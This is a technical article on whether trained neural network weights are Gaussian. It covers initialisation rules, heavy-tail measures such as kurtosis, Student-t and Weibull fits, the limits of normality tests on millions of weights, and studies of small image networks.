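# Are the Weights of Trained Neural Networks Gaussian? Weight Distributions, Their Tails and Interpretability

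## Weights, their starting values and the Gaussian zero model

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, built from simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A weight (also called a connection or parameter) is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit feeds into another. The weights between two layers make up a weight matrix $W$, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit, so $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has several such matrices in every block. Some are used for attention, which moves information between tokens (word fragments), and others are feed-forward matrices, which process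 each token separately.

Training starts from random weights, called the initialisation, and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples. The initial weights are often drawn from a Gaussian, or normal, distribution (the bell curve), and a histogram of the weights after training often still looks like a bell. Bellido and Fiesler (1993) asked whether trained weights are actually normally distributed in a conference paper titled *Do Backpropagation trained neural networks have normal weight distributions?* Backpropagation is the standard way to compute how each weight should change.

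The question now matters to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. One of its aims is to read a network roughly as a programmer reads source code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* says that weights are the most natural thing to read for this purpose, because a weight describes one unit's direct effect on another in every context, while a unit's output is specific to one input. According to the same paper, weights are hard to read because a single neuron contributes to several features of the computation, which vary with the context.

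The number of weights also makes them hard to interpret. A square matrix in a model 4,096 units wide has 16.8 million entries, and almost none of them is zero. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) found fewer than 200 exact zeros per matrix in a sample from Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Nearly every input to such a matrix is therefore connected to nearly every output. Drawing a readable wiring diagram means picking out the unusual connections, which requires a description of the usual ones. This description is a zero model (statisticians say null model), the distribution the weights would follow if no connection stood out. The Gaussian is the obvious candidate, partly because many networks' starting weights are drawn from one.

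### How weights start

Reed and Marks (1999) give the standard reason for random starting weights in their textbook *Neural Smithing*. If all units in a layer started with the same weights, they would respond identically and receive identical corrections, so the layer would work as if it had one unit. The starting weights should also be small, so that units do not begin on the flat part of their nonlinear function, where they learn slowly.

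How small depends on the width of the layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the rule for networks that use the ReLU, a nonlinear function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Take a unit with $n$ inputs $x$ and independent weights $w$ of mean zero. The variance of its weighted sum $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,E[x^2].$$

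Because the ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric signal to zero, $E[x^2]$ is half the variance of the previous layer's sums. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by $\tfrac{1}{2}n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$. In a deep network these factors compound, so the signal grows or shrinks exponentially unless each factor is close to one. Setting each factor to one gives the weights a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{2/n}$.

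For a layer of an image network with 3×3 filters and 64 channels, $n$ is 9 × 64 = 576 and $\sigma$ is 0.059. With 512 channels, $\sigma$ is 0.021. Earlier practice was to set $\sigma$ to 0.01 in every layer. He et al. calculated that, in a network with ten such layers, this makes the training signal at the second layer about 17,000 times weaker than it is under their rule, which would explain why very deep networks had stalled.

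This derivation doesn't require Gaussian weights. It uses their variance, zero mean and symmetry, which a uniform distribution (every value in an interval equally likely) can also have. Uniform starting values are common. *Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (2018) describes the older convention, uniform between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the replacement that Glorot and Bengio proposed in 2010, uniform between $\pm\sqrt{6}/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the widths of the layers on either side. PyTorch still initializes its basic linear layer uniformly on $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. If a network initialized this way ends up with bell-shaped weights, that shape did not come from the starting distribution.

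Most language models start with weights drawn from a Gaussian or something near it. GPT-2's recipe, which *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) follows, uses $\sigma = 0.02$. In a model of $L$ blocks, it multiplies this by $1/\sqrt{2L}$ for the matrices that write into the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. The value 0.02 remains the default in the Hugging Face library for the models in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026). Other recipes set $\sigma$ according to the model's width and clip the tails. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company Arcee drew every weight from a Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.5/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the model's width, and allowed no value beyond $3\sigma$. The baseline models in *ArchSpace* (2026) are also clipped at $3\sigma$.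 For Arcee's largest model, which is 3,072 units wide, $\sigma$ is 0.009. An unclipped Gaussian would put about 25,000 of the 9.4 million entries of a square matrix of that width beyond $3\sigma$. Clipping leaves none there at the start, so any weight that ends up beyond three times the starting $\sigma$ got there through training.

One model can also use several starting distributions, so "the initial distribution of the weights" is often defined for each matrix but not for the model as a whole. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, Ding lists $\sigma = 0.02$ for the matrices on the input side of each layer and $0.02/\sqrt{64} = 0.0025$ for those on the output side. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) uses $\sigma = d^{-1/2}$ for the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and $(2.5d)^{-1/2}$ for the matrices inside the blocks. A model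 in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) uses a Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$ for the embeddings, a much narrower Gaussian for the body, and a uniform distribution for the output layer.

### The bell curve and its tails

The Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has the density

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(w-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A Gaussian is completely determined by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For weights, $\mu$ is usually close to zero, so $\sigma$ is the main number that matters. The body of the distribution is the bulk of common values, and the tails are the rare values far from zero. There is no sharp border between them, but the Gaussian formula determines how fast the tails thin out. About 68% of values lie within one $\sigma$ of the mean, 0.27% lie beyond $3\sigma$, and roughly one in 1.7 million lies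 beyond $5\sigma$. A matrix of 16.8 million Gaussian weights would therefore have about ten beyond $5\sigma$.

A heavy tail holds more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same spread. The usual single-number measure is excess kurtosis,

$$\frac{E[(w-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3,$$

where subtracting 3 makes the Gaussian come out at zero. A uniform distribution scores −1.2, and a Gaussian clipped at $3\sigma$ about −0.2. Positive values usually point to heavy tails.

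The Student-t family describes heavy tails with one extra parameter. Its density is proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

where $s$ sets the width and $\nu$, the degrees of freedom, sets the weight of the tails. For large $\nu$ the curve becomes Gaussian. For small $\nu$ it still looks like a bell, but its tails fall off as a power of $w$, which is far slower than the Gaussian's exponential decline. Excess kurtosis is $6/(\nu-4)$ when $\nu$ is above 4, and below that (down to $\nu = 2$, where the variance itself stops being finite) it is infinite. With $\nu = 5$ and the same standard deviation as before, the matrix of 16.8 million weights would have about 22,000 values beyond $5\sigma$ instead of ten. On an ordinary histogram those 22,000 are almost invisible, being about 0.13% of the total.

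Different tails can have nearly the same excess kurtosis. The Student-t distribution with $\nu = 5$ has an excess kurtosis of 6. A matrix of 16.8 million Gaussian weights plus one weight at $100\sigma$ has nearly the same value, because kurtosis averages fourth powers and that one weight adds about 6. Someone interpreting individual connections would treat this matrix very differently from one with Student-t weights.

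Heavy tails can also arise when no individual connection is unusual. A reader commenting on *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a survey of GPT-2 by the AI safety company Conjecture, pointed out that a Student-t distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances. For example, pooling equal numbers of Pythia's starting weights with $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.0025$ gives an excess kurtosis of 2.8, about that of a Student-t with $\nu = 6$, even though every weight was drawn from a Gaussian and no training has happened. Pooling matrices can therefore easily produce a heavy tail, and the same can happen within a single matrix if its rows differ in spread.

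### Three claims inside the zero model

Someone who calls the weights "Gaussian noise plus a few outliers" is making three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the marginal distribution, meaning the distribution of a matrix's values regardless of their position, is a bell curve. The second is that the weights are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. If both hold, the weights are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) Gaussian, as they are at a Gaussian initialisation. The third and boldest claim is that the weights in the bell curve carry no learned information, so a reader can ignore them and look only at the outliers.

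A bell-shaped histogram does not imply that the weights are independent, because it doesn't record their positions in the matrix. Shuffling all the entries of a trained matrix leaves the histogram unchanged but changes what the layer computes. More generally, Ding notes that two matrices with the same marginal distribution can implement different functions. In an extreme case, 4,096 numbers drawn from a Gaussian are repeated as every row of a square matrix. The histogram is still close to a bell curve, but all the units do the same thing, which is the degenerate layer that Reed and Marks warned about. Real models depart from independence in less extreme ways. Conjecture found that GPT-2's weights look Gaussian in a histogram, but the singular values of its weight matrices, the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions, do not follow the pattern that independent Gaussian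 weights would produce.

A matrix that also passed every test for independence could still be full of learned content. Suppose an untrained network has random Gaussian weights, and a second network learns to copy it exactly, weight for weight. The second network's matrices are statistically indistinguishable from noise, even though training produced every number in them. Learned information is a relation between the weights and the data or task that shaped them, so a statistic computed from the weights alone cannot measure it. Testing whether the weights in the bell hold learned content requires an intervention, such as removing them or replacing them with fresh draws of the same $\sigma$, and checking whether the network still works.

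A poor Gaussian fit is also weak evidence that the network has learned any particular strong connection, because a matrix's weights can be non-Gaussian for mundane reasons, such as uniform initialization or rows with unequal spread.

### One matrix, or one weight across many runs

In this literature, "the distribution of the weights" can mean the spread of values within one trained matrix, which a histogram of a released model shows. It can also mean the spread of the final values of a single weight, such as the one in row 3 and column 7, when the network is retrained from many random starts.

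Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, studied how weights vary across training runs. They trained the same small network on images of handwritten digits 1,000 times from Gaussian starting weights and 1,000 times from uniform ones, and analysed three of its weight matrices, each 10×10. This gave 1,000 values per matrix position for each kind of start, compared with 100 values in any one matrix. After training, the weights no longer matched a model of independent Gaussian weights, but a Gaussian model that allows correlations described them well. Agreement on their test does not show that individual weights are Gaussian. Before training, the uniform weights agreed with an independent Gaussian model of the same variance about as closely as the Gaussian weights did. The test compared sums over many entries, averaged over 1,000 matrices,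 and such averages come out close to Gaussian even when the individual weights are not.

The numbering of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, which suggests that the two distributions might coincide. Swapping two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2018) shows that in plain fully connected networks, if the starting weights are i.i.d. and the training rule treats all units alike, as the common ones do, the matrices between hidden layers stay row- and column-exchangeable at every step of training. That is, reordering the rows or the columns does not change the joint distribution of the weights across random starts. Every position in such a matrix therefore has the same across-run distribution.

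Exchangeability is weaker than independence, however. By a theorem of the probabilist David Aldous that Tsuchida and colleagues use, the entries of an infinite exchangeable matrix behave like

$$W_{ji} = f(A, B_j, C_i, D_{ji}),$$

with one random number $A$ shared by the whole matrix, one for each row, one for each column, and one private to each entry. Within a single run $A$ takes a single value, and every weight in the matrix shares it.

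The two distributions can therefore differ in shape. Suppose each run produces a Gaussian matrix, but $\sigma$ varies from run to run. Each matrix's histogram is then Gaussian, but the values at any one position across runs have heavier tails than a Gaussian. If each run instead fills the matrix with copies of a single Gaussian draw, the distribution across runs is exactly Gaussian, but each histogram is a spike. Neither case is realistic, but they show that applying a result about ensembles of networks to a single matrix requires further argument. Someone interpreting a released model usually has only one run.

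## How to test whether millions of weights are Gaussian

Ordinary statistical tools can be used to check whether the weights in one trained matrix follow a bell curve, but statisticians developed most of them for samples of tens or hundreds, and one matrix in a large language model holds millions of weights. At that size, plots show the shape of the distribution more clearly, but significance tests stop being useful.

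### Histograms and quantile plots

A histogram with linear axes shows the body of a distribution but almost nothing of its tails. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If they are Gaussian and the histogram's bars are a tenth of a standard deviation wide, the tallest bar holds about 670,000 weights and the bar at $4\sigma$ holds about 225. If the weights follow a Student-t distribution with $\nu = 5$, the bar at $4\sigma$ holds about 3,200, fourteen times as many. That bar is still less than half a percent as high as the tallest one, so the Gaussian and Student-t tails look the same on a chart a few hundred pixels high.

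A logarithmic vertical axis fixes this. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is a constant minus $w^2/2\sigma^2$, so a Gaussian becomes a downward parabola. A Laplace distribution, which is two exponential decays back to back, becomes a tent with straight sides, and the sides of a Student-t flare outwards. Beyond about $5\sigma$ the bars hold only a few weights each, so their heights are noisy. Putting the logarithm of the weights' absolute values on the horizontal axis also helps, because it spreads out the values near zero that an ordinary histogram lumps into a bar or two. Ding used histograms of this kind to confirm a second population of very small weights in some Qwen matrices.

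A histogram judged by eye is weak evidence that weights are Gaussian. Conjecture's 2023 post on GPT-2 called the weights nearly Gaussian based on histograms. Fabien Roger replied in the comments that some of the curves didn't look Gaussian even without the outliers, and that exponential decays fitted them well while Gaussians didn't. Another commenter noted that the post gave no specific evidence for a Gaussian, and described once taking other data for Gaussian, then for something like a Student-t, before recognising a mixture of many Gaussians with similar means. A further reply objected that adding enough Gaussians together can reproduce almost any curve, so calling something a mixture explains little.

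Roger's complaint was about "some" of the distributions in a post that also covered activations (the outputs of units) and gradients, so it may not apply to the weights. Another comment, which reported tails between Gaussian and exponential, was about activations only. Nobody in the thread measured how well either curve fitted. Conjecture said in its *Addendum*, a follow-up on the Pythia models, that it had no simple formula for the distribution of trained weights, which it now described as heavy-tailed. But the histograms it compared with Gaussian and logistic samples were of singular values, which also depend on correlations between the weights.

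A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot makes the comparison more exact. It plots the sorted weights against the values that a standard Gaussian would have at the same ranks. Gaussian weights give a straight line with slope $\sigma$. Heavy tails bend away from the line, upwards on the right and downwards on the left. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, drew such plots for small image networks, with the Gaussian and the Laplace as references. Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, drew one for a feed-forward matrix from the language model Mistral-7B, where the Student-t gave a much straighter line than the Gaussian. To check whether a different width would fix the Gaussian's fit, they also narrowed it to 0.6 of its best-fitting width. It then matched the peak of the histogram but not the larger values.

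A Q-Q plot can also distinguish cases that excess kurtosis cannot. Student-t weights with $\nu = 5$ curve smoothly away from the line, while Gaussian weights with one extra weight at $100\sigma$ follow the line except for one stray point. However, the plot exaggerates the tails. For a matrix of 16.8 million weights, the 5% of weights beyond $2\sigma$ take up more than half of the plot's width. The plot also doesn't give a number, which is needed to compare hundreds of matrices.

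### Why significance tests mislead at this scale

A normality test measures how far a sample departs from a Gaussian and then works out how often a truly Gaussian sample of the same size would depart that far by chance. That frequency is the p-value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves,

$$D = \max_w \left| F_n(w) - \Phi\left(\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma}\right) \right|,$$

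where $F_n(w)$ is the share of the $n$ weights that are at most $w$ and $\Phi$ is the same share for a standard Gaussian. Chance gaps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the larger the sample, the smaller the departure that counts as significant.

With millions of weights, a kurtosis test can detect very small departures from a Gaussian. The standard error of kurtosis in a Gaussian sample is about $\sqrt{24/n}$, which is 0.0012 for 16.8 million weights. An excess kurtosis of 0.01 is then more than eight standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce it less than once in a quadrillion samples. Yet a Student-t distribution with that excess kurtosis has $\nu = 604$ and would put about twelve weights beyond $5\sigma$, compared with about ten for a Gaussian.

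Normality tests can reject nearly Gaussian data well before the sample reaches millions of values. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies four tests to 15,494 heights whose histogram looks normal, and all four reject normality. The KS distance is 0.018, against a threshold of 0.0074. For 16.8 million values the threshold would be about 0.0002, and even perfectly Gaussian weights would fail after being saved in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for released models. The format keeps only eight binary digits of precision, so many weights round to the same value, and this rounding alone produces a KS distance of nearly 0.001. The p-value also assumes independent draws, which the weights of a trained matrix usually are not. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research in information systems, points out that p-values in very large samples go quickly to zero, so a low one can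 accompany a result of no practical significance.

The alternative is to report an effect size, which measures how far the weights depart from a Gaussian, and judge whether it is large enough to matter. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on radio signals, avoids the Shapiro–Wilk normality test because it has more than 100,000 test samples. It treats errors as approximately normal if their skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and excess kurtosis are both between −1 and 1. *WaterSIC* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, uses the KS distance without the test. In Llama-2-7B, the distance from the best-fitting Gaussian was below 1% in every feed-forward matrix and every attention value and output matrix, and the query and key projections deviated most. A distance of 0.5% would be more than twenty times the rejection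 threshold for a matrix of this size, but it is a very good fit for a compression method that assumes Gaussian weights.

How small the KS distance $D$ should be depends on the purpose, and $D$ is not very sensitive to the tails. Only 0.13% of Gaussian values lie above $3\sigma$, so a matrix could have eight times that share there and still keep $D$ below 1%. Some published limits are also loose. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), which studies activations, combines the KS test with an effect-size threshold of 10%. The Laplace distribution differs from a Gaussian of the same variance by at most 6.2%, and the uniform distribution by at most 5.7%, so both would pass a 10% limit on $D$.

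Another effect size, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted a Gaussian model to the weights from repeated training runs and used this distance to track how far it moved from the model that described the starting weights. The distance was much greater for larger layers, so comparing layers of different sizes would require scaling.

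### Excess kurtosis and fitted ν

Kurtosis averages fourth powers, so it depends mostly on the tails. In a Gaussian, the 68% of values within one $\sigma$ of the mean contribute less than 4% of that average. A distribution can therefore have the same kurtosis as a Gaussian and look nothing like one. For example, a weight that is zero with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt{3}$ with probability 1/6 each has variance 1 and fourth moment 3, the same as a standard Gaussian.

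In *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) conclude that the weights truly follow a Gaussian, largely because skewness and kurtosis, averaged over all the layers and modules of several large models, were near 0 and 3. That conclusion is too strong. The averages are evidence against strong asymmetry and very heavy tails in most matrices, but they provide little information about the body of the distribution, and they can hide a few very different matrices. Kurtosis is also unstable when tails are heavy. For a Student-t with $\nu$ of 8 or less, the sampling variance of kurtosis is infinite, so the measured value depends on the few largest weights.

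Fitting a Student-t distribution gives a measure of tail heaviness that is less sensitive to single weights than kurtosis is. The fit usually uses maximum likelihood, which picks the degrees of freedom $\nu$ and width $s$ that make the observed weights most probable. Each weight contributes through $\ln(1 + w^2/(\nu s^2))$, which grows very slowly, so one extreme weight has little influence. The single weight at $100\sigma$ that raises a Gaussian matrix's excess kurtosis to 6 lowers its fitted $\nu$ only to a few hundred, which is Gaussian for practical purposes. Fitted $\nu$ is therefore good for measuring heaviness that many weights share, but it detects lone outliers poorly. It also can't describe tails lighter than a Gaussian's, such as those of clipped or uniform starting weights.

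Dotzel and colleagues suggest, based on fits to many networks, that a distribution counts as normal from about $\nu = 10$ upwards. A Student-t with $\nu = 10$ has an excess kurtosis of 1, so this cutoff agrees with the rule of thumb in the radio paper. A matrix of 16.8 million weights at the cutoff would have about 3,900 values beyond $5\sigma$, compared with about ten for a Gaussian. That difference may be harmless when designing a number format, but someone who interprets every weight beyond $5\sigma$ as a learned connection would get thousands of candidates from a matrix that counts as normal under both rules.

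### The Weibull plot and its Gaussian reference value

Ding measures the body instead, using the sizes of the weights, $|w|$. If sizes follow a Weibull distribution with shape $k$ and scale $\lambda$, the share of them that are at most $x$ is

$$F(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-(x/\lambda)^k\right).$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms twice gives

$$\ln(-\ln(1-F)) = k\ln x - k\ln\lambda,$$

so on these axes Weibull sizes lie on a straight line with slope $k$. Laplace weights give $k = 1$ exactly. Ding discards the smallest and largest 10% of sizes in each matrix and fits the line to the rest by least squares.

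The sizes of Gaussian weights don't follow a Weibull distribution, but a line fitted to them still has a definite slope. For Gaussian weights, $F(x) = \mathrm{erf}(x/\sigma\sqrt{2})$, where erf is the error function, a standard integral of the bell curve. The size at rank $F$ is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(F)$, and the coordinates on the plot are

$$X = \ln\sigma + g(F), \qquad g(F) = \ln\left(\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(F)\right), \qquad Y(F) = \ln(-\ln(1-F)).$$

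The least-squares slope, with $F$ running evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, is

$$k_0 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)} \approx 1.2054.$$

The slope is the same for every Gaussian matrix, since $\sigma$ only shifts the points sideways. Ding checked its value on Pythia matrices saved before training and got 1.205 ± 0.001.

The reference value depends on the trimming because the Gaussian points lie on a curve. Near zero, $F$ is proportional to $x$ and the slope is 1. Far out, $1-F$ falls roughly as $\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$ and the slope approaches 2. It is 1.05 at the 10th percentile of sizes, 1.24 at the median and 1.47 at the 90th percentile. The logarithm spreads the tiniest sizes far out to the left, where the slope is close to 1, and points that far from the centre pull hard on a fitted line. Fitting more of the data therefore lowers $k$, as Ding's calculated values show:

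| Share of sizes fitted | $k$ for Gaussian weights |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.151 |
| 90% | 1.191 |
| 80% | 1.205 |
| 70% | 1.215 |
| 50% | 1.227 |

A fitted $k$ can be interpreted only by comparing it with the Gaussian reference value for the same trimming. In trained feed-forward matrices, Ding's median $k$ was 1.195 for the middle 80% of the weights and 1.143 for all of them. Perfectly Gaussian weights show a drop of 0.054, so this drop of 0.052 is not evidence of heavy tails.

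The trimmed fit uses only the middle 80% of absolute values, which for a Gaussian run from $0.13\sigma$ to $1.64\sigma$, so it contains no information about extreme weights. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, multiplying each of the largest 1.7 million by a thousand would not change $k$. Kurtosis is sensitive to extreme weights but can barely change when the body of the distribution is unusual. Ding's nine Qwen matrices with an unusual body had a $k$ about 70 robust standard deviations away from that of other feed-forward matrices, but their excess kurtosis was only about three away. Using both measures helps distinguish a lone outlier from a heavy tail, since either can raise kurtosis. A Gaussian matrix with one weight at $100\sigma$ keeps its $k$ of 1.205, while Student-t weights with $\nu = 5$ give about 1.15.

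### False heavy tails from pooling

Both measures go wrong when someone pools matrices that differ in spread. For a mixture of Gaussians with mean zero and different standard deviations, the kurtosis is

$$\frac{E[w^4]}{E[w^2]^2} = \frac{3\,E[\sigma^4]}{E[\sigma^2]^2}.$$

The pooled kurtosis is 3 if every $\sigma$ is the same and more than 3 otherwise, so pooling Gaussians can make the tails look heavier but not lighter. In an equal mix of $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, the average of $\sigma^2$ is 5 and the average of $\sigma^4$ is 41, so the kurtosis is 3 × 41/25 = 4.92. This mix has about 170 times as many values beyond five standard deviations as a single Gaussian.

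Ding reports a real case from Pythia-70m, the smallest model in its family. After a single training step, one fit to the pooled feed-forward and attention output matrices of all six layers, 14.2 million weights, gave $k = 1.153$, while separate fits to the starting matrices gave 1.205. The network had learned essentially nothing by then, so the difference came from pooling matrices with different spreads. The model's initialization uses $\sigma = 0.028$ for matrices on the input side of each layer and 0.015 for those on the output side, which by the formula above gives the pooled weights an excess kurtosis of about 1.1. The false shift in $k$ is almost three times the full range of feed-forward medians that Ding found across twelve trained models. Fitting each matrix separately avoids this, as does dividing each matrix by its own $\sigma$ before pooling. Neither helps if the rows within a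 matrix differ in spread, so the same check is needed row by row.

### Weibull, gamma and lognormal fits compared

Ding chose the Weibull after comparing it with two other common distributions for positive numbers, the gamma and the lognormal, on 1,220 matrices from six models. Ding fitted each distribution to the middle 80% of sizes and scored it first on how probable it made those sizes, then on how well it predicted the 99th percentile, which the fit had not used.

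The Weibull had the best score on the fitted range in all 475 ordinary feed-forward matrices. It scored best on none of the nine unusual Qwen matrices, which none of the three distributions fitted well. Among the other groups, its lowest share was on 64 query and key projections from one type of attention layer, where it scored best on 62% and the gamma on 34%. The gamma was usually close, with a median log-likelihood only about 0.0002 per weight worse. Over millions of weights, that difference is statistically decisive even though it is tiny in practice, so the prediction test is more informative. For the feed-forward matrices, the median error in the predicted 99th percentile was a factor of 1.26 for the Weibull, 1.45 for the gamma and 5.7 for the lognormal.

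The comparison that favoured the Weibull didn't include the Gaussian, so it isn't evidence against Gaussian weights. Among the candidates, the Weibull also fitted best on all 128 matrices from the very start of training, which were Gaussian or almost exactly so. It is also unsafe as a zero model for outliers. If the Weibull line fitted to a Gaussian body is extended outwards, it puts the 99th percentile at $3.15\sigma$ instead of the true $2.58\sigma$, and the largest of 16.8 million weights at about $9\sigma$ instead of near $5.4\sigma$. Someone using that line to look for unusual connections would miss a weight at $8\sigma$.

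A broader family, the generalized gamma, does contain the Gaussian. Its density is proportional to

$$x^{ac-1}\exp\left(-(x/\beta)^c\right).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale, $a = 1$ gives the Weibull distribution, $c = 1$ gives the gamma, and $a = 0.5$ with $c = 2$ gives the distribution of the absolute values of Gaussian weights. Ding's median fit on the 128 early matrices was $a = 0.502$ and $c = 1.997$, so the method recovers a Gaussian when the weights are Gaussian. Ding did not run it on trained matrices, where the fitted $a$ and $c$ would have directly measured how far the body of the distribution had moved from a Gaussian.

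## Trained image classifiers and small networks

Early neural networks had too few weights to show whether their distribution was Gaussian. In *High Order and Multilayer Perceptron Initialization*, Thimm and Fiesler remark that researchers often assume weights are normally distributed, and cite a 1993 paper by Bellido and Fiesler that asked whether backpropagation produces such weights. One of Thimm and Fiesler's benchmark tasks was to predict a year's sunspot activity from that of the previous twelve years. A network for this task with ten hidden units has 120 first-layer weights. With 120 weights, the standard error of kurtosis is about 0.45, so a Student-t with $\nu = 10$, whose excess kurtosis is 1, would be only just distinguishable from a Gaussian.

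Image classifiers have far more weights, and most measurements of those weights show tails heavier than a Gaussian's. The measured heaviness depends on the network, the length of training, and the family of curves the researchers chose to fit.

### Laplace-like tails in networks trained on digits

Fortuin and colleagues measured trained weights to find better priors for Bayesian neural networks. Such a network starts with a prior, an assumed distribution of weights, and updates it with data instead of learning a single value for each weight. The usual prior is an independent Gaussian. To test whether that was realistic, they trained ordinary networks without penalizing large weights, since a penalty would have built an assumption about the distribution into the result.

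They trained two small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One was fully connected, with three layers and 100 hidden units per layer. The other was convolutional, so it slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. It had two convolutional layers with 64 channels and 3×3 filters, followed by one fully connected layer. They trained both for 450 epochs (passes through the data) and cut the learning rate tenfold after each third of the run.

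After training, the weights of both networks had clearly heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fit those tails reasonably well. A Laplace distribution puts 1.4% of weights beyond $3\sigma$, about five times the Gaussian share. In a layer connecting 100 units to 100 others, it would put eight or nine of the 10,000 weights beyond $5\sigma$, where a Gaussian would almost certainly put none.

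The same team then trained ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They fitted a Student-t to the weights of each layer. The fitted $\nu$ was small in the lower layers, near the image, and much larger in the higher ones, where the weights were approximately Gaussian.

They borrow their explanation from neuroscience. A cell in the visual system typically responds to one small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. If a network unit learns to do the same, its weights will be large inside the patch and close to zero everywhere else. A histogram of the weights of many such units has a tall peak at zero and a few large values, so it is heavy-tailed. Units in higher layers should respond to larger patches, so fewer of their weights would be near zero and the histogram would look more Gaussian.

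Fortuin and colleagues offered this reasonable guess as an assumption that would make the results unsurprising, but they did not test it. It fits the first layer of the fully connected network best, because each unit there has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, and most of those pixels can lie outside a small patch. Even there, the peak of small weights and the wide tail could come entirely from the outer pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always blank. If blank pixels enter the network as zeros, the weights attached to them receive hardly any updates and stay near their small starting values while the central ones grow.

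The explanation fits ResNet20 less well because a 3×3 filter has only nine weights, which leaves little room for a patch and its surroundings. According to the paper's appendix, $\nu$ also came from a multivariate Student-t, in which one random scale multiplies every weight in a group, here apparently the nine weights of a filter. A small $\nu$ may therefore mean mainly that some filters are strong as a whole and others weak, rather than that each filter contains a few strong weights. For someone reading the network, that would point to unusual pairs of channels rather than unusual single connections.

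Fortuin and colleagues also tested whether heavy-tailed priors improve Bayesian neural networks. In fully connected networks, these priors generally gave lower error than Gaussian priors on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. In convolutional networks, Gaussian priors did better in almost all cases, although the differences were small without further adjustments to the Bayesian method. The convolutional network's trained weights also had Laplace-like tails, so the shape of their histogram was a poor guide to which prior worked best.

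### Training length and learning rule

The weights of small networks can also stay Gaussian for a long time. In *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks*, Qu, Wardak and Gong (2022) tracked the weights of a fully connected MNIST network with four hidden layers and Gaussian starting weights over 550 epochs. The weights stayed Gaussian for about 200 epochs and developed heavy tails over roughly the next 20, after which the shape of the distribution stabilised. If the experiment had stopped at epoch 100, it would have counted as evidence for Gaussian weights. Fortuin and colleagues trained for 450 epochs, well past the point where this network changed, but the learning rates differed, so the timing may not carry over.

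The learning rule can also affect the shape of the weight distribution. *Error-driven Input Modulation* (2022) compared backpropagation with PEPITA, a rule that replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on an input altered by the error. In the output layer, a normal curve fitted the backpropagation weights well, with or without dropout (switching off random units during training), while the PEPITA weights were much closer to a Student-t distribution. The comparison rests on curves drawn over histograms, which could easily miss a moderately heavy tail, but the difference in shape between the two rules is visible.

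The working notes *What generic regularities exist in trained vs. untrained networks?* tracked five copies of a 169-parameter network as they learned a step function. The notes claim that weights generally spread out and their tails lengthen during training. However, the histograms pool all layers and include the biases (the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum), so they are weak evidence about any single weight matrix.

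### What an alpha-stable fit assumes

The largest claims about heavy tails come from researchers who fitted alpha-stable distributions. In its symmetric form, this family has a scale $c$ and a tail index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. For most values of $\alpha$ the density has no closed formula, so the definition uses the characteristic function, the average of $e^{itw}$ over all weights $w$:

$$E[e^{itw}] = \exp(-|ct|^{\alpha}).$$

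The distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation $c\sqrt{2}$ when $\alpha = 2$, and Cauchy, which is the Student-t with $\nu = 1$, when $\alpha = 1$. Another parameter controls asymmetry. Every member with $\alpha$ below 2 has infinite variance and a density that falls off as $|w|^{-(1+\alpha)}$ (*Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2025).

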